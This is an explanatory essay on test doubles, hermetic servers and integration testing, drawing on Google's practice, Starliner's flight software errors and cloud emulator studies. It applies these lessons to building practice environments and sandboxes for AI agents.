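# Mocks, hermetic builds and integration tests as a precedent for AI agent sandboxes

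## Mocks, live tests and agent sandboxes explained

A software test runs some code under known conditions and compares what the code does with what it should do. But very little code works alone. A shop's website, for example, calls a payment company to charge a card, a mail service to send the receipt and a database to store the order. Engineers call these outside parts dependencies. A test of the shop's code can use the real dependencies or simpler substitutes.

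Engineers have long disagreed about when tests should replace real components with stand-ins. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) describes two camps. One uses real components where it can and replaces only the awkward ones, while the other replaces every component with interesting behaviour. Developers now face the same choice when they build practice environments for AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line.

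### Why tests replace real parts

A test double is anything that replaces a real dependency in a test. The name comes from the stunt double in films. Engineers often use "mock" informally for any test double, but the word also has a narrower meaning, given below.

One reason to use test doubles is speed. Trenk and Bly's chapter on testing practice at Google, *Test Doubles*, gives the example of a function that sends a request to an outside server and stores the reply in a database. A handful of tests against the real server and database might be fine, but thousands would probably take hours. Test doubles can also save money, because a real credit card service charges a fee for each transaction.

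Engineers also want tests to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result each time. A test that reads a web page over the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as an overloaded server or an edit to the page. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Trenk and Bly worry that developers who see enough of these failures will stop trusting the tests and ignore real failures too.

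Some dependencies also have real-world effects. Fowler's example is an order system that emails the customer when the warehouse has run out of stock, and customers shouldn't receive that email every time an engineer runs the tests. Finally, a double can return a rare error as often as the engineer likes, whereas a real service seldom fails on request.

The engineer gives up fidelity, which is how closely the double behaves like the thing it replaces. Graves explains in *Larger Testing*, a companion chapter to Trenk and Bly's, that the engineer who writes a double usually did not write the real service and can be wrong about how it behaves. Even a correct double goes stale, because the owners of the real service may change it without knowing that the double exists. Graves calculates that if a system uses two doubles that are each 10% accurate, the chance of a bug when the real parts come together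 is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. The 10% is an invented figure and the formula treats every inaccuracy as a bug, so the result is not a measurement, but it does show that small inaccuracies add up.

Three kinds of double matter here. A stub returns fixed answers and keeps no state, so nothing sent to it affects its later replies. A fake is a working but simplified implementation that keeps state, such as a database held in memory. A mock, in the narrow sense, checks which calls the code made to it. Fowler takes these terms from a book by Gerard Meszaros. Trenk and Bly prefer the real implementation to any of them, and a fake to a stub or a mock. An integration test runs several real components together.

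### One payment program, four tests

Take a program that charges a customer's credit card, which is also Trenk and Bly's running example, and suppose that it has two faults.

One is a careless retry. The program sends a charge, the payment company carries it out, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The program can't distinguish this from a request that never got through, so it tries again and the customer pays twice. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the large payment company Stripe, warns that a charge may also have gone through when the reply reports an internal server error. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the remedy, an idempotency key, which is a unique label that the program attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe's server returns the saved result of the first instead of charging again. The faulty program creates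 a new key for every attempt, so the server treats the retry as a new purchase.

The other fault is that the program reads errors in an outdated format. Suppose the payment company moves the reason for a declined card to a different field of its reply. The program checks the old field, finds no refusal, and sends the warehouse a shipping order.

The test that takes the least work uses a stub, a few lines of code that answer "charged" to every request. Trenk and Bly show a stub of this sort. The test can still confirm that the program rejects an expired card before contacting the payment service. With slightly more work, the engineer can make the stub report a lost connection first and a success second. The program then retries and passes, but the stub keeps no list of charges, so the test misses the second charge. It also misses the new error format, because the stub keeps returning the responses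 its author wrote.

Stripe's own test server, stripe-mock, has similar limits. It validates the data in a request but then ignores them, and it returns a success even when the tester wants a particular error. Neither of the two faults would show up in a test against it. A stub can't harm customers itself, but engineers may wrongly conclude from a passing test that their code works.

A mock can catch a faulty retry if its author thinks to check that both calls carried the same key. Counting the calls is not enough, because a correct program also calls twice after a lost connection. But an engineer who knows to check the key has probably written the retry correctly already.

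The **fake** is a double that keeps a ledger in memory. The test has the fake record the charge but withhold its reply. After the program retries, the test finds two charges in the ledger instead of one. This catches the fault without anyone predicting which calls the program would make, but it works only if the fake treats keys as the real service does. If the fake ignored keys, a correct program would appear to charge twice, and if it merged any two charges for the same amount, the faulty program would pass. One existing fake, *localstripe*, imitates Stripe's server and can run on an engineer's laptop. It stores data between requests, so a customer created in one request is there in the next.

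When the real service changes its error format, a fake is no better than a stub until somebody updates it. To catch such changes, Trenk and Bly recommend contract tests, which run against both the fake and the real service to check that they agree. A contract test that includes a declined card would fail soon after the format changed, as long as somebody keeps running it. This upkeep is the main drawback of a fake, so Trenk and Bly want the team that owns the real service to write and maintain the fake.

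If no fake is available, Trenk and Bly suggest running a private copy of the real server software that the test controls, which they call a hermetic credit card server. Hermetic means depending only on declared inputs, with access to everything else blocked. The word is also commonly used for builds, which turn source code into a finished program. *Hermeticity*, from the documentation of the widely used build tool Bazel, describes a build isolated from outside services and from whatever else is installed on the machine. According to the Google Testing Blog, the practical reason to make tests hermetic is that network access makes them slower and may make them flaky. Hermeticity helps with determinism but does not guarantee it, because a sealed server can still read the clock or finish two parallel jobs in a different order from one run to the next.

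A private copy runs the payment company's own code for handling keys, so if the test cuts the connection at the right moment, the double charge appears just as it would in real use. The copy returns the current error format only if it is up to date, and the isolation that makes the test repeatable also keeps new versions out. Graves notes that hermeticity and fidelity are often in direct conflict, and this is a small example.

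However, a shop can rarely get a payment company's server software, so the closest substitute is a test service that the company runs. Stripe's *Testing* describes one that moves no money and accepts special card numbers, some of which are always declined. It is less isolated than a private copy because one test can leave a card in a state that affects the next test that uses it. It is also less complete than the live service. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, the card networks process nothing and the identity product performs no checks.

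A private copy or a test service should cause almost no harm, but only while it stays separate from the live system. With Stripe, a shop uses the same code for testing and live use, and the access key determines which mode the code runs in. If someone pastes the live key into the test configuration file by mistake, a test purchase becomes a real one.

**The live service** is the real outside system, with real users, data or money behind it. Fidelity is no longer a concern, and the first declined card reveals the changed error format. The retry fault is harder to find because live connections seldom drop at exactly the wrong moment. A hundred purchases could go through without a problem unless the tester cuts the connection on purpose. When the fault does appear, the test has already charged a real card twice.

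Stripe's terms forbid testing in live mode with real card details. Graves advises more generally against automated tests that call another company's real service, partly because the traffic can cost money. He also warns that a test that changes data in a live system may have effects that users see, or may block later changes. Running the test again does not undo any of this. Google engineers said in a talk that even some of a company's own shared systems cannot handle test calls that have a further effect each time they arrive.

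### An agent in the program's place

Suppose we replace the payment program with an agent that has a browser, a card number and the instruction to buy a pair of socks. The sock task comes from TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025), which describes an agent trying to buy a pair on Amazon in a simulated Chrome browser. The agent receives a grade and earns a reward signal if the purchase is good.

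An arrangement like this is an agent environment, which consists of the machines, tools, data and scoring code that an agent works with in training or evaluation. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the agent attempts a task many times. The scoring code gives each attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the kinds of action that scored well more likely. The tasks can be very small. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* points out that an agent has to learn to scroll and click before it can plan a holiday. An evaluation can use the same machines and scoring code, but it leaves the model unchanged. People use the score to judge what the agent can do, or what damage it might cause while doing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that AI laboratories have put billions into training environments.

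The builder of the sock-buying task has to supply a shop, and has the same options as the payment engineer. A stub would be a set of saved web pages that stay the same whatever the agent does. A fake would be a simplified imitation of a shop that tracks the basket, stock and orders. For a private copy, the builder would install real shop software on a machine cut off from the internet. Or the agent could use the live shop with a real card.

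Both faults carry over with little change. The page may hang after the agent clicks "buy", and the agent may click again. The saved pages then record nothing, the toy shop shows two orders if its author made it count them, and the live shop sends two pairs of socks and two bills. The live shop may also reword its message for a declined card. An agent that has practised only on the old wording may not understand the new one, and testing it on the old pages cannot show whether it does.

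The reasons for using a double also apply to training agents, some of them more strongly. Training repeats a task so often that fees and waiting times multiply, and two attempts are hard to compare when a shop's stock changes from hour to hour. Low fidelity causes an additional problem in training. A test doesn't change a payment program that wrongly passes it, but if an agent orders twice and still gets full marks in a toy shop, training makes it more likely to order twice again.

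A sandbox is the mechanism that limits what a program or agent can read, change or reach. (Stripe uses the word for its test service, which is a different thing.) The environment gives the agent a shop to buy from, and the sandbox stops the agent's browser from opening any other site. How realistic the shop is doesn't depend on how well the machine is sealed, so a very realistic shop may run on a machine with an open internet connection.

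Software engineers have used all four designs for many years and have written a lot about the faults their test doubles missed, the trouble their live tests caused and the gaps in their isolation. What we can expect of agent environments based on that record depends partly on how much an agent resembles the payment program, which never tried to find a way out of its test and could not suspect that it was in one.

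## Google's move away from mocking frameworks

Google's engineers have written at length about how the company adopted test doubles heavily and later changed its mind. An older dispute about what mocks are for helps explain their account, because the inventors of mocks had warned against some of what Google went on to do.

### Where mocks came from

Mocking grew out of a problem that a group of British developers had in 1999. They kept adding functions to their objects (bundles of data and the functions that work on it) only so that tests could read the objects' internal state. According to Methods & Tools' *Responsibility Driven Design with Mock Objects*, their manager disliked these functions, known as getters, and banned them. The developers needed another way to tell whether an object had done its job, so they began to check the calls it made to other objects.

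Mackinnon, Freeman and Craig (2000) proposed the technique in *Endo-Testing* and called it mock objects. The test replaces a real object that the code depends on with a dummy, which runs checks from inside the running code. North stresses in *the end of endotesting* that the dummy can fail as soon as it receives an unexpected call.

Fowler illustrates the change with a program that has to fill an order for 50 units of Talisker whisky from a warehouse. In an ordinary test, the engineer creates a real warehouse object that holds 50 units, runs the code, and checks that the order is filled and the warehouse is empty. In the mock version, the engineer replaces the warehouse with a mock set up to expect one query about whether 50 units are in stock, answer yes, and then expect one instruction to remove 50 units. The test passes if the order is filled and both calls arrive in that sequence.

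Fowler distinguishes between classical and mockist schools of testing. Both would replace a mail service in a test, but a classicist would use a real warehouse object because it is fast, harmless and easy to create, while a mockist would mock it anyway.

### The case for mocks

Mockists mock even parts that give no trouble because, in their view, a mock helps the developer design the program. They see isolating the code as a side benefit. Suppose a developer starts with the shop's checkout page and writes its test before any payment code exists. She has to decide what the checkout needs from the payment part, and she records this as expectations on a mock. Those expectations become the specification for the payment part, which she writes next, mocking whatever it needs in turn. *Need Driven Development* (2005) quotes a passage by the mockists saying that both the services an object requires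 and the services it provides shape the interfaces.

Mocks also make bad designs unpleasant to test, which mockists consider an advantage. InfoQ's *Presentation* (2008), a summary of a talk by Nat Pryce and Steve Freeman, treats a long or complex test as a good indication of a design flaw. If an object needs nine mocks before a test can run, it probably interacts with too many other objects.

Fowler also describes two practical advantages of mockist tests. They need less setup, because the engineer creates one real object and mocks its immediate neighbours instead of building them and their dependencies. A bug also usually breaks only the tests of the object that contains it. With classical tests, a bug in a widely used object can cause failures across the system, and someone has to work out which came first.

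But the design argument only works if the developer can change the interface. Walnes (2004), in *OT2004 : Mock Objects*, admits that he and his colleagues first used mocks at the edges of their systems, in place of databases, web applications and external libraries, and that this "turned out to be a bad approach". They did better once they mocked only types they could change. Freeman, Mackinnon and colleagues (2004), in *Mock Roles, not Objects*, likewise call mocks less interesting for isolating tests from third-party libraries than most people think. An awkward mock gives developers a reason to improve their own interface, but it is no use as design advice when the interface belongs to somebody else's library.

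*mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* (2009) reports a talk in which Freeman recommended that developers define their own interface at the system's edge and test the adapter behind it with the real external system. A shop that followed this advice would write its own function for charging a card, mock that function rather than Stripe's library when testing the checkout, and keep all the code that calls Stripe in the adapter. The outdated error format from the payment example would then be in the adapter, where a test against the real service could find it. Mocks are now most familiar as stand-ins for somebody else's service, a use their inventors gave up more than twenty years ago.

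Classical testers object that mockist tests are tied too closely to the implementation. The engineer has to think about how the order will call the warehouse, and if a colleague later rearranges those calls without changing the result, the test breaks. The mock's expectations can also be wrong, and then the tests pass and hide the error. Classical tests also serve as small integration tests, and Fowler thinks mockist tests lose that benefit. Mockists knew about at least the first problem. *Articles and Papers*, from the makers of the early mocking framework jMock, warns that tests which specify too much slow development, and tells users to specify what should happen "and no more".

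Fowler prefers the classical style, but admits he had tried the mockist style only on toy programs. He also knows many good developers who are happy with it. He says more firmly that either style also needs broader tests of the whole system.

### What happened at Google

A mocking framework is a library that generates a test double from a line or two of code, so that nobody has to write one by hand. This is useful when the real object needs a dozen other objects before it can exist. Google adopted the frameworks with few guidelines on how to use them. Trenk and Bly write that it took several years and countless tests for engineers to realize that tests that used them "required constant effort to maintain while rarely finding bugs". Bender, in *Testing Overview*, another chapter on Google's practice, reports that some engineers even declared "no more mocks!"

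The maintenance work came from tests that repeated details of the code. In one of Trenk and Bly's examples, a test should check whether a greeting contains the user's name. But it also requires the words "Good morning!", a version number and a picture of the sun, so changing any of these breaks it. Engineers at Google jokingly call such tests change-detector tests.

Another example suggests why such tests found so few bugs. A test named "credit card is charged" sets the replies of five functions in advance, then checks that the program called the payment function with the right card and amount. The test makes the payment function return "false", which elsewhere in the chapter means that the charge failed. The test still passes, because with these doubles it can only check that the program made the call.

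This is one company's account, and Trenk and Bly give no count of bugs caught or hours spent. They also say that practice still varies widely between teams. The account is not a fair test of the mockist style either, because they say that style requires strict guidelines when engineers design the code, and most engineers at Google wrote code that suited the classical style by default. I would not expect a small team of convinced mockists to have the same experience. Google's experience better illustrates what happens when thousands of engineers can produce doubles very easily and have no particular reason to limit their use.

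Google has since adopted one of the mockists' rules. In *Testing on the Toilet*, a series of one-page advice sheets first posted in Google's restrooms, Trenk and Kennedy (2020) tell engineers not to mock types they don't own. If the real implementation is unsuitable and nobody can supply a fake, the engineer should write a wrapper around the type and mock the wrapper. The first reader to comment asked how to test the wrapper. Freeman's answer for adapters, which is to test them with the real implementation, would work here too.

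### The order of preference

Trenk and Bly prefer to test with real implementations, because the test then runs the same code that customers will use. A bug in a dependency may make the test fail, and they welcome that, since the program would not have worked in production either. They accept the mockists' complaint that one bug can make many tests fail, but they find that engineers with good tools can usually trace the failures to the change responsible.

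To be used in a test, the real implementation has to be fast, deterministic and easy to construct. There is no fixed limit for "fast", since an extra second per test may be reasonable with five tests but not with 500. In borderline cases, Google recommends using the real implementation until its slowness becomes a problem. Simple values such as dates and sums of money never need a test double.

If the real implementation is unsuitable for a test, the next choice is a fake, because a fake keeps state that the test can inspect, such as the ledger of charges in the payment example.

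A stub ranks below a fake because its author has to write the real service's answers by hand, and nothing checks that they are right. But a stub is a quick way to test how the program handles an unusual error or a customer with exactly three past transactions. Trenk and Bly want each stubbed reply to relate directly to what the test checks, and they treat a long list of stubs as a warning.

Their last resort is the interaction check, the job of a mock in the narrow sense. They illustrate its weakness with a number sorter. A test can hand the sorter a mock of a sorting method and confirm that the sorter called it, but the mock can't sort, so the test says nothing about whether the numbers end up in order. (Stubs and interaction checks do different jobs, one supplying replies and the other inspecting calls, so the ranking between these two is looser than the rest.)

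When engineers check calls, Trenk and Bly ask them to separate calls that change state from calls that don't. Sending an email, saving a record or charging a card changes something outside the program, while looking up a user or reading a file does not. Engineers should generally check only the state-changing calls. If the program looks up a user, it will do something with the answer, and the test can check that result. Checking the lookup as well adds nothing, and the test will break when somebody rearranges the lookups.

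Google makes an exception when the number or order of calls matters. A cache, for example, is meant to avoid repeated database queries, but the result looks the same whether or not it works, so a test has to count the queries. Fowler, a convinced classicist, makes the same exception.

The builder of an agent environment faces this choice when writing the scoring code. The sock-buying agent may search, browse by category or go back twice before it orders, and may take a different route on the next attempt. Scoring code that requires a particular sequence of clicks would reject good purchases. A safer method is to check afterwards that the shop's order records contain one pair of socks. This state check still depends on how accurately the fake shop records orders.

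### Rules for fakes

Trenk and Bly say a fake must have perfect fidelity, "but only from the perspective of the test". For example, a real service might turn a piece of text into a hash, a short code that identifies it. If the service guarantees only that different texts get different hashes, the fake's hashes don't have to match the real ones. But a fake database must return an error for a duplicate record if the real one does. Speed and memory use usually don't matter, though a performance test can't use a fake.

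This standard is harder to apply to an agent. An engineer who tests a payment program can read the code and see which replies it uses. An agent may act on anything on the screen, including details the builder thought irrelevant.

A fake need not support everything that the real service does, but it should raise an error immediately when the program calls something unsupported, so that the engineer learns it is unsuitable for that test. An unwanted success, like those from Stripe's test server, is worse and harder to notice. When an agent is using the fake, it may see the error before an engineer does. It may mistake the error for a fact about the shop and look for a way around it, and rewarding that would teach it a habit that is useless anywhere else. An agent environment therefore needs to report unsupported calls separately to its builders, and probably to discard the attempt.

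Trenk and Bly would have the team that owns the real service also own the fake, because that team knows when the service changes. This takes real work, which is worthwhile if hundreds of engineers use the fake but may not be if only a handful do. To keep the number of fakes down, they advise writing one for the database and none for the many pieces of code that call it. If the owners refuse to provide a fake, the users can wrap their own calls to the service in one place and write a fake of the wrapper. This fake is usually much smaller because the users need only some of the service's functions.

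Even the owners' fake needs contract tests, which check that it behaves like the real service. A contract test for a database might save the same record twice and check that the fake and the real service return the same error. The tests run more slowly against the real service, but only the fake's owners need to run them. Graves describes a variant, popular outside Google, in which users write down the replies they rely on and the owners run those examples against the real service, so the owners find out before release if a change will break users' code.

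Contract tests don't cover behaviour that nobody thought to include, and researchers have measured how far some emulators of commercial cloud services differ from the real ones. An outside shop or bank also has little reason to maintain a fake of itself for people who train agents. So the builder of the environment has to write the fake and notice when the real system changes, which Trenk and Bly try to avoid.

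Google's most popular way of handling a service outside the test is to record its traffic. A large test runs against the real service and saves the traffic, and smaller tests replay the saved replies. Graves explains that the replay works only while the program's requests match the recording. If they change, the engineer has to record again. In a 2023 talk, Google engineers said it was also hard to decide how often to re-record and to handle requests that contain dates or random values. Recordings suit a payment program that sends the same few requests every time. An agent chooses its own requests, so it would soon make one that isn't in the recording. Some builders of agent environments have a language model write the replies instead.

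### Test sizes and hermetic servers

Advice about test doubles is easy to ignore, but Google also has rules that its testing tools can enforce. Bender describes how these rules sort tests into three sizes by what they may use while running.

| Size | Where the test runs | Network access | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One process, in many languages one thread | None, and no disk access | The logic of a piece of code |
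| Medium | One machine, with several processes if needed | Only within that machine | Code together with a real database or browser |
| Large | Several machines if needed | Other machines allowed | A whole system and its configuration |

A test's size is separate from its scope, which is how much code it is meant to check. A test of a single date picker may need a whole browser, which makes it medium. A test of most of a server's logic can be small if doubles replace the database and the files. As a very rough guide, Google aims for 80% narrow unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% tests of the entire system.

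The limits mainly keep tests from accessing remote machines, which Bender calls by far the biggest source of slowness and nondeterminism in most systems. Even in a suite of a couple of hundred tests, tracing a few random failures a day takes a lot of time. Some Google engineers facing slow or unreliable suites stopped running the tests when they submitted code.

Enforcement varies by programming language. For Java, Google runs tests under a custom security manager, which fails any small test that tries to open a network connection. Bender describes the limits as a sandbox that stops engineers from shooting themselves in the foot. They are meant only to catch mistakes, such as forgetting that a function uses the network, and not to contain a program that searches for a way around them.

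Tests of all sizes should be as hermetic as possible, which takes some work for a web application. The Google Testing Blog explains the use of hermetic servers for applications such as Gmail, where an end-to-end test has to run everything from the user's request to the response without using the network. Graves describes two earlier approaches. Testing in production needs no extra setup, but any faulty code is already live when the test runs. A shared test system avoids this, but engineers disrupt each other's tests, and booking time slots stops working as the number of engineers grows. With hermetic servers, each test starts its own servers, which nobody else can disturb.

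Such a copy usually includes some fakes. In Graves's example of a social network with advertising, the engineers replace the databases with in-memory versions and leave out a server that isn't relevant to the test, so that the rest is more likely to fit on one machine. The real servers then depend on fakes, and the test is only as faithful as those fakes are.

A private copy also starts out empty, so someone has to fill it with data. A test of a social network needs plausible users with plausible friends. In their talk, the Google engineers give the example of Google Earth, where a testable copy might need terabytes of map data. Anyone building an imitation shop for agents has the same job on a smaller scale, since a shop with three products and no past orders gives an agent little practice at choosing.

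### Coding agents and test doubles

Google's trouble began when a tool made test doubles very easy to write. Coding agents, which write and change programs on a developer's behalf, make them even easier to write. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 public code repositories. They chose repositories that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, and attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one.

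Agents made 11,035 commits that added or changed test files, and 3,934 of these (36%) added a test double. Of the 158,326 other commits that touched tests, 40,966 (26%) added one. The paper's abstract gives the 36% as a share of "commits made by coding agents", which is too loose, because the share of all 48,563 agent commits would be about 8%.

Some of the gap may reflect which projects use agents most. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors within the same repository, and found a small difference in projects with many agent commits (a median of 36% against 28%) and a negligible one in projects with few (27% against 24%). The comparison group may also include code written by agents, because developers can commit it without crediting the agent.

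Hora and Robbes detected doubles by searching for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". A manual check of 100 of the commits found 94 correct. The method is accurate enough for counting doubles but less reliable for identifying their kind, since so many developers call every double a mock. Agents had added something named "fake" in 32% of the repositories where they added doubles, and other contributors had done so in 57%. They interpret this as agents using a narrower range of doubles. I'm less sure, because the other contributors usually made more test commits per repository and so had more chances to use each word at least once.

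Hora and Robbes counted test doubles but did not measure how many bugs the tests missed, and they left the quality of the tests to future work. Some of the doubles were probably good choices, and some followed project instructions. The home automation project Home Assistant, where 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added doubles, has a configuration file with an instruction for agents to mock external services. The file in browser-use, a project for controlling web browsers, has an instruction never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added doubles, and two of them seemed to have nothing to do with a language model.

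## Starliner and cloud emulators: faults that simulated parts let through

Google's engineers reported that tests full of test doubles rarely found bugs, but they did not count the bugs that got through. Two other cases are better documented. Boeing tested a spacecraft partly against simulated parts and discovered two serious software errors only after launch. Researchers sent identical requests to commercial cloud services and to local emulators of them, then counted the differences.

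### Starliner's clock

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to take NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. It first went into space on 20 December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket. About half an hour after liftoff it should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit, but it didn't because its clock was wrong by 11 hours.

The capsule set its clock by reading the time from the rocket. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, but Starliner read the time before then. SpaceNews reports that John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, told reporters the software lacked the requirement to wait for the terminal count. After the capsule separated from the rocket, the software therefore treated the engine firing as many hours in the past and skipped it. Controllers in Houston had to command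 the firing themselves, and a poor radio link delayed them. By the time the capsule reached orbit, it had used too much fuel to dock with the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which supplied the rocket, had simulated the launch together, but the simulation ended when the capsule separated, a few minutes too early to show the missed firing. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, Mulholland explained that a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, so the team divided the mission into segments and tested each one separately. The team also hadn't realized how much depended on the timer. He said a test that continued through the first engine firing would have revealed the error.

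Tests of two consecutive segments can both pass and still miss an error like this. The clock went wrong during the countdown, but this had no visible effect until after separation. A test of the next segment would presumably start with the clock set correctly, so it would pass too.

Mulholland blamed only the point at which the test stopped, not the simulated rocket. He was defending his own programme in hindsight, but NASA also thought testing should have found the error. Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reproduces the agency's statement that testing missed both of Starliner's software errors "despite their detectability".

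### The missing thruster map

The clock failure prompted Boeing's engineers to search the rest of the software, and they found the other error while the capsule was still in orbit. Shortly before re-entry, Starliner splits in two. The crew module returns to Earth behind a heat shield, while the service module, which carries thrusters, moves clear and burns up in the atmosphere.

The software needs a "jet map", a list of the service module's thrusters and valves, to fire the right thrusters. It needs one map while the crew and service modules are joined and another after they separate. Boeing had adapted the service module's propulsion controller from an older design, and the controller's interface documents included only the map for the joined spacecraft, as SpaceNews reported from a later briefing. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged the heat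 shield. Paul Hill, a former flight director on NASA's safety panel, spoke of potential "catastrophic spacecraft failure" in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

When Boeing formally tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the thrusters, so the engineers used an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. Mulholland said the emulator did not have the correct map either, so the test did not show the problem. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. The engineers ran the separation sequence on it, identified the error and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before it landed. Jim Chilton, who led Boeing's space business, doubted that they would have found the error if the clock failure had not prompted them to look.

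Mulholland said that more thorough testing could have caught the thruster error, but his own explanation points to the emulator. A complete simulated mission with the same emulator would probably have passed, whereas a short test of the separation sequence on the real controller would have failed, as it did during the flight. Catching the clock error therefore required a longer test, while catching the thruster error required a more accurate part than the emulator.

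In its summary of the review team's findings, NASA calls for end-to-end tests with emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system" to uncover problems. When the review ended in July 2020, the team had made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) lists among these a full "run for record" before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible. Boeing had not done an end-to-end test before the 2019 flight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020).

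Tests of this kind take a lot of time. Before Starliner's second uncrewed flight, Boeing simulated the whole mission over five days. SpaceDaily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation* describes several months of preparation for the test, including weeks of dry runs.

They don't find everything either. NASA traced the capsule's radio trouble to interference, and 36 of the 37 interruptions happened over northern Europe and Russia. A laboratory simulation would include that interference only if someone had thought to add it. On the second uncrewed flight, three of the service module's thrusters failed, according to a later Aerospace America article on Starliner's problems.

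### How cloud emulators differ from the cloud

Many software teams also rely on imitations of systems they don't control. Their programs often keep files and records on computers rented from Amazon or Microsoft. A cloud emulator is a program on the developer's own machine that accepts the same requests as the rented service, so the developer can switch between them by changing only an address in a settings file. Because an emulator keeps state, it is a kind of fake. It may store everything in a simple table in memory, while the real service spreads copies over many machines.

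*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used emulators with the services they imitate. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator for its Azure storage services. LocalStack, from an independent company, imitates many of Amazon's services. The paper examined its versions of S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database.

The researchers used a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied requests. It sent each sequence of requests to both the emulator and the real service. After every request, they compared the replies, including any error messages, and checked the stored data. A sequence stopped when the replies differed. They ran the fuzzer on each emulator for more than ten hours, until it found nothing new.

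The five services offered 255 operations, such as "create a container" or "delete a table". The emulator and the real service behaved differently on 94 of them, or 37%. The proportion ranged from 1 of 15 operations for Azure's table storage to 27 of 53 for DynamoDB. About three-quarters of the DynamoDB differences came from features that LocalStack had not yet implemented. Developers usually notice these quickly because the emulator returns an error.

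Within the 94 operations, Mazhar and colleagues counted 98 separate differences and sorted them by their effect on a developer:

| Effect | Azurite | LocalStack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes on the emulator and may fail on the cloud | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Code fails on the emulator although it works on the cloud | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| The emulator's error is less helpful or misleading | 9 | 9 | 18 |

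The false passes are the most dangerous. For example, a program can place a lease on a stored file, which works like a temporary lock. Azure rejects a change to the lease if the new lease's label is in the wrong format, but Azurite accepts the change without checking the format. Both emulators also often accepted requests to private resources without the permission that the real services require.

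Some differences don't appear in the replies. If a program deletes a container of files and then tries to restore it, Azure and Azurite both report success, but Azure restores the container with its files while Azurite creates an empty one. Mazhar and colleagues found seven such cases that only a check of the stored data revealed.

Many of the faults came from incomplete documents, rather like Starliner's thruster map. Cloud companies publish machine-readable specifications of their services, and emulator developers generate part of their code from these specifications. But the specification for Azure's file storage gives limits for only 63 of 107 parameters, and any rule it omits is also missing from the generated code. Some of the missing rules appear in the accompanying prose, which the code generators can't use.

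When the fuzzer asked for a lease far longer than the documented 60-second limit, Azurite correctly reported an invalid request, but Azure itself returned an internal server error. For a tester, this mismatch is still a fault in the emulator, because customers' programs have to handle the responses Azure actually gives.

### Three calls to Azure

One of the clearest differences takes only three requests. A program creates a container, deletes it, and immediately creates another with the same name.

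| Request | Azurite's reply | Azure's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Create the container | Created | Created |
| Delete it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Create it again | Created | Error: the container is being deleted, try later |

Azurite and Azure send identical replies to a request to delete a container, but Azurite replies after deleting it, while Azure replies first and deletes it in the background. Azure's deletion takes longer if there is more to delete, and a program that tries to reuse the container's name before it finishes gets an error.

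If the program instead requests something in the deleted container, Azurite always returns a "not found" error. Azure may return success or a conflict, depending on how far the deletion has got.

A test in Microsoft's DurableTask software project deletes and recreates a container in this way. It always passed on Azurite but failed when the researchers ran it on Azure. A correct program has to wait and try again, but a developer who tests only on Azurite has no reason to write that code. An agent trained on Azurite would likewise never see the error and could not learn to wait.

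### The effect on real projects

A fuzzer tries operations that most programs never use, so the 37% figure doesn't show how many ordinary tests are wrong. To find out, Mazhar and colleagues ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services.

Of the 893 tests that called a cloud service, 100 (about 11%) gave a different result, and these came from five projects. DurableTask accounted for 79 of them. Without that project, the figure falls to 21 out of 792, or less than 3%. Most projects would probably see little effect, but in an unlucky one, most of the tests could be unreliable. Fixing seven operations in Azurite would have corrected 75 of DurableTask's 79 results.

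Of the 100 tests, 96 were false passes, which passed on the emulator and failed on the real service. Only four were false alarms, which did the opposite, although the fuzzer had found more false alarms than false passes. This is probably because nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators, so a false alarm interrupts work until somebody changes the test or avoids the operation. False passes remain because they don't interrupt anyone. Any test double that a team uses for years is likely to collect them too, and the team can't judge its accuracy by how rarely it causes trouble.

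### What contract tests would catch

These doubles have a few types of fault. A contract test could in principle catch all of them, but some are much harder to catch than others.

| Fault in the double | Example | Would a contract test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong assumption | Starliner's emulator lacked the second thruster map | Yes, if it ran the separation sequence on the real controller |
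| Missing error | Azurite accepts a badly formed lease label | Yes, if it included a bad label |
| Lost state | Azurite restores a deleted container without its files | Only if it looked inside the container afterwards |
| Timing | Azurite finishes a deletion before it replies | Sometimes, depending on how quickly the real service finishes |
| Drift after an update | The payment company moves the reason for a declined card | Yes, the next time somebody ran it |

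If a program and its test double are built on the same wrong assumption, the program will work with the double despite the mistake. A contract test can expose the mistake even if its author shares the assumption, because it checks against the real part, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what the author believes. Boeing's engineers did something similar when they ran the separation sequence on the real controller during the flight.

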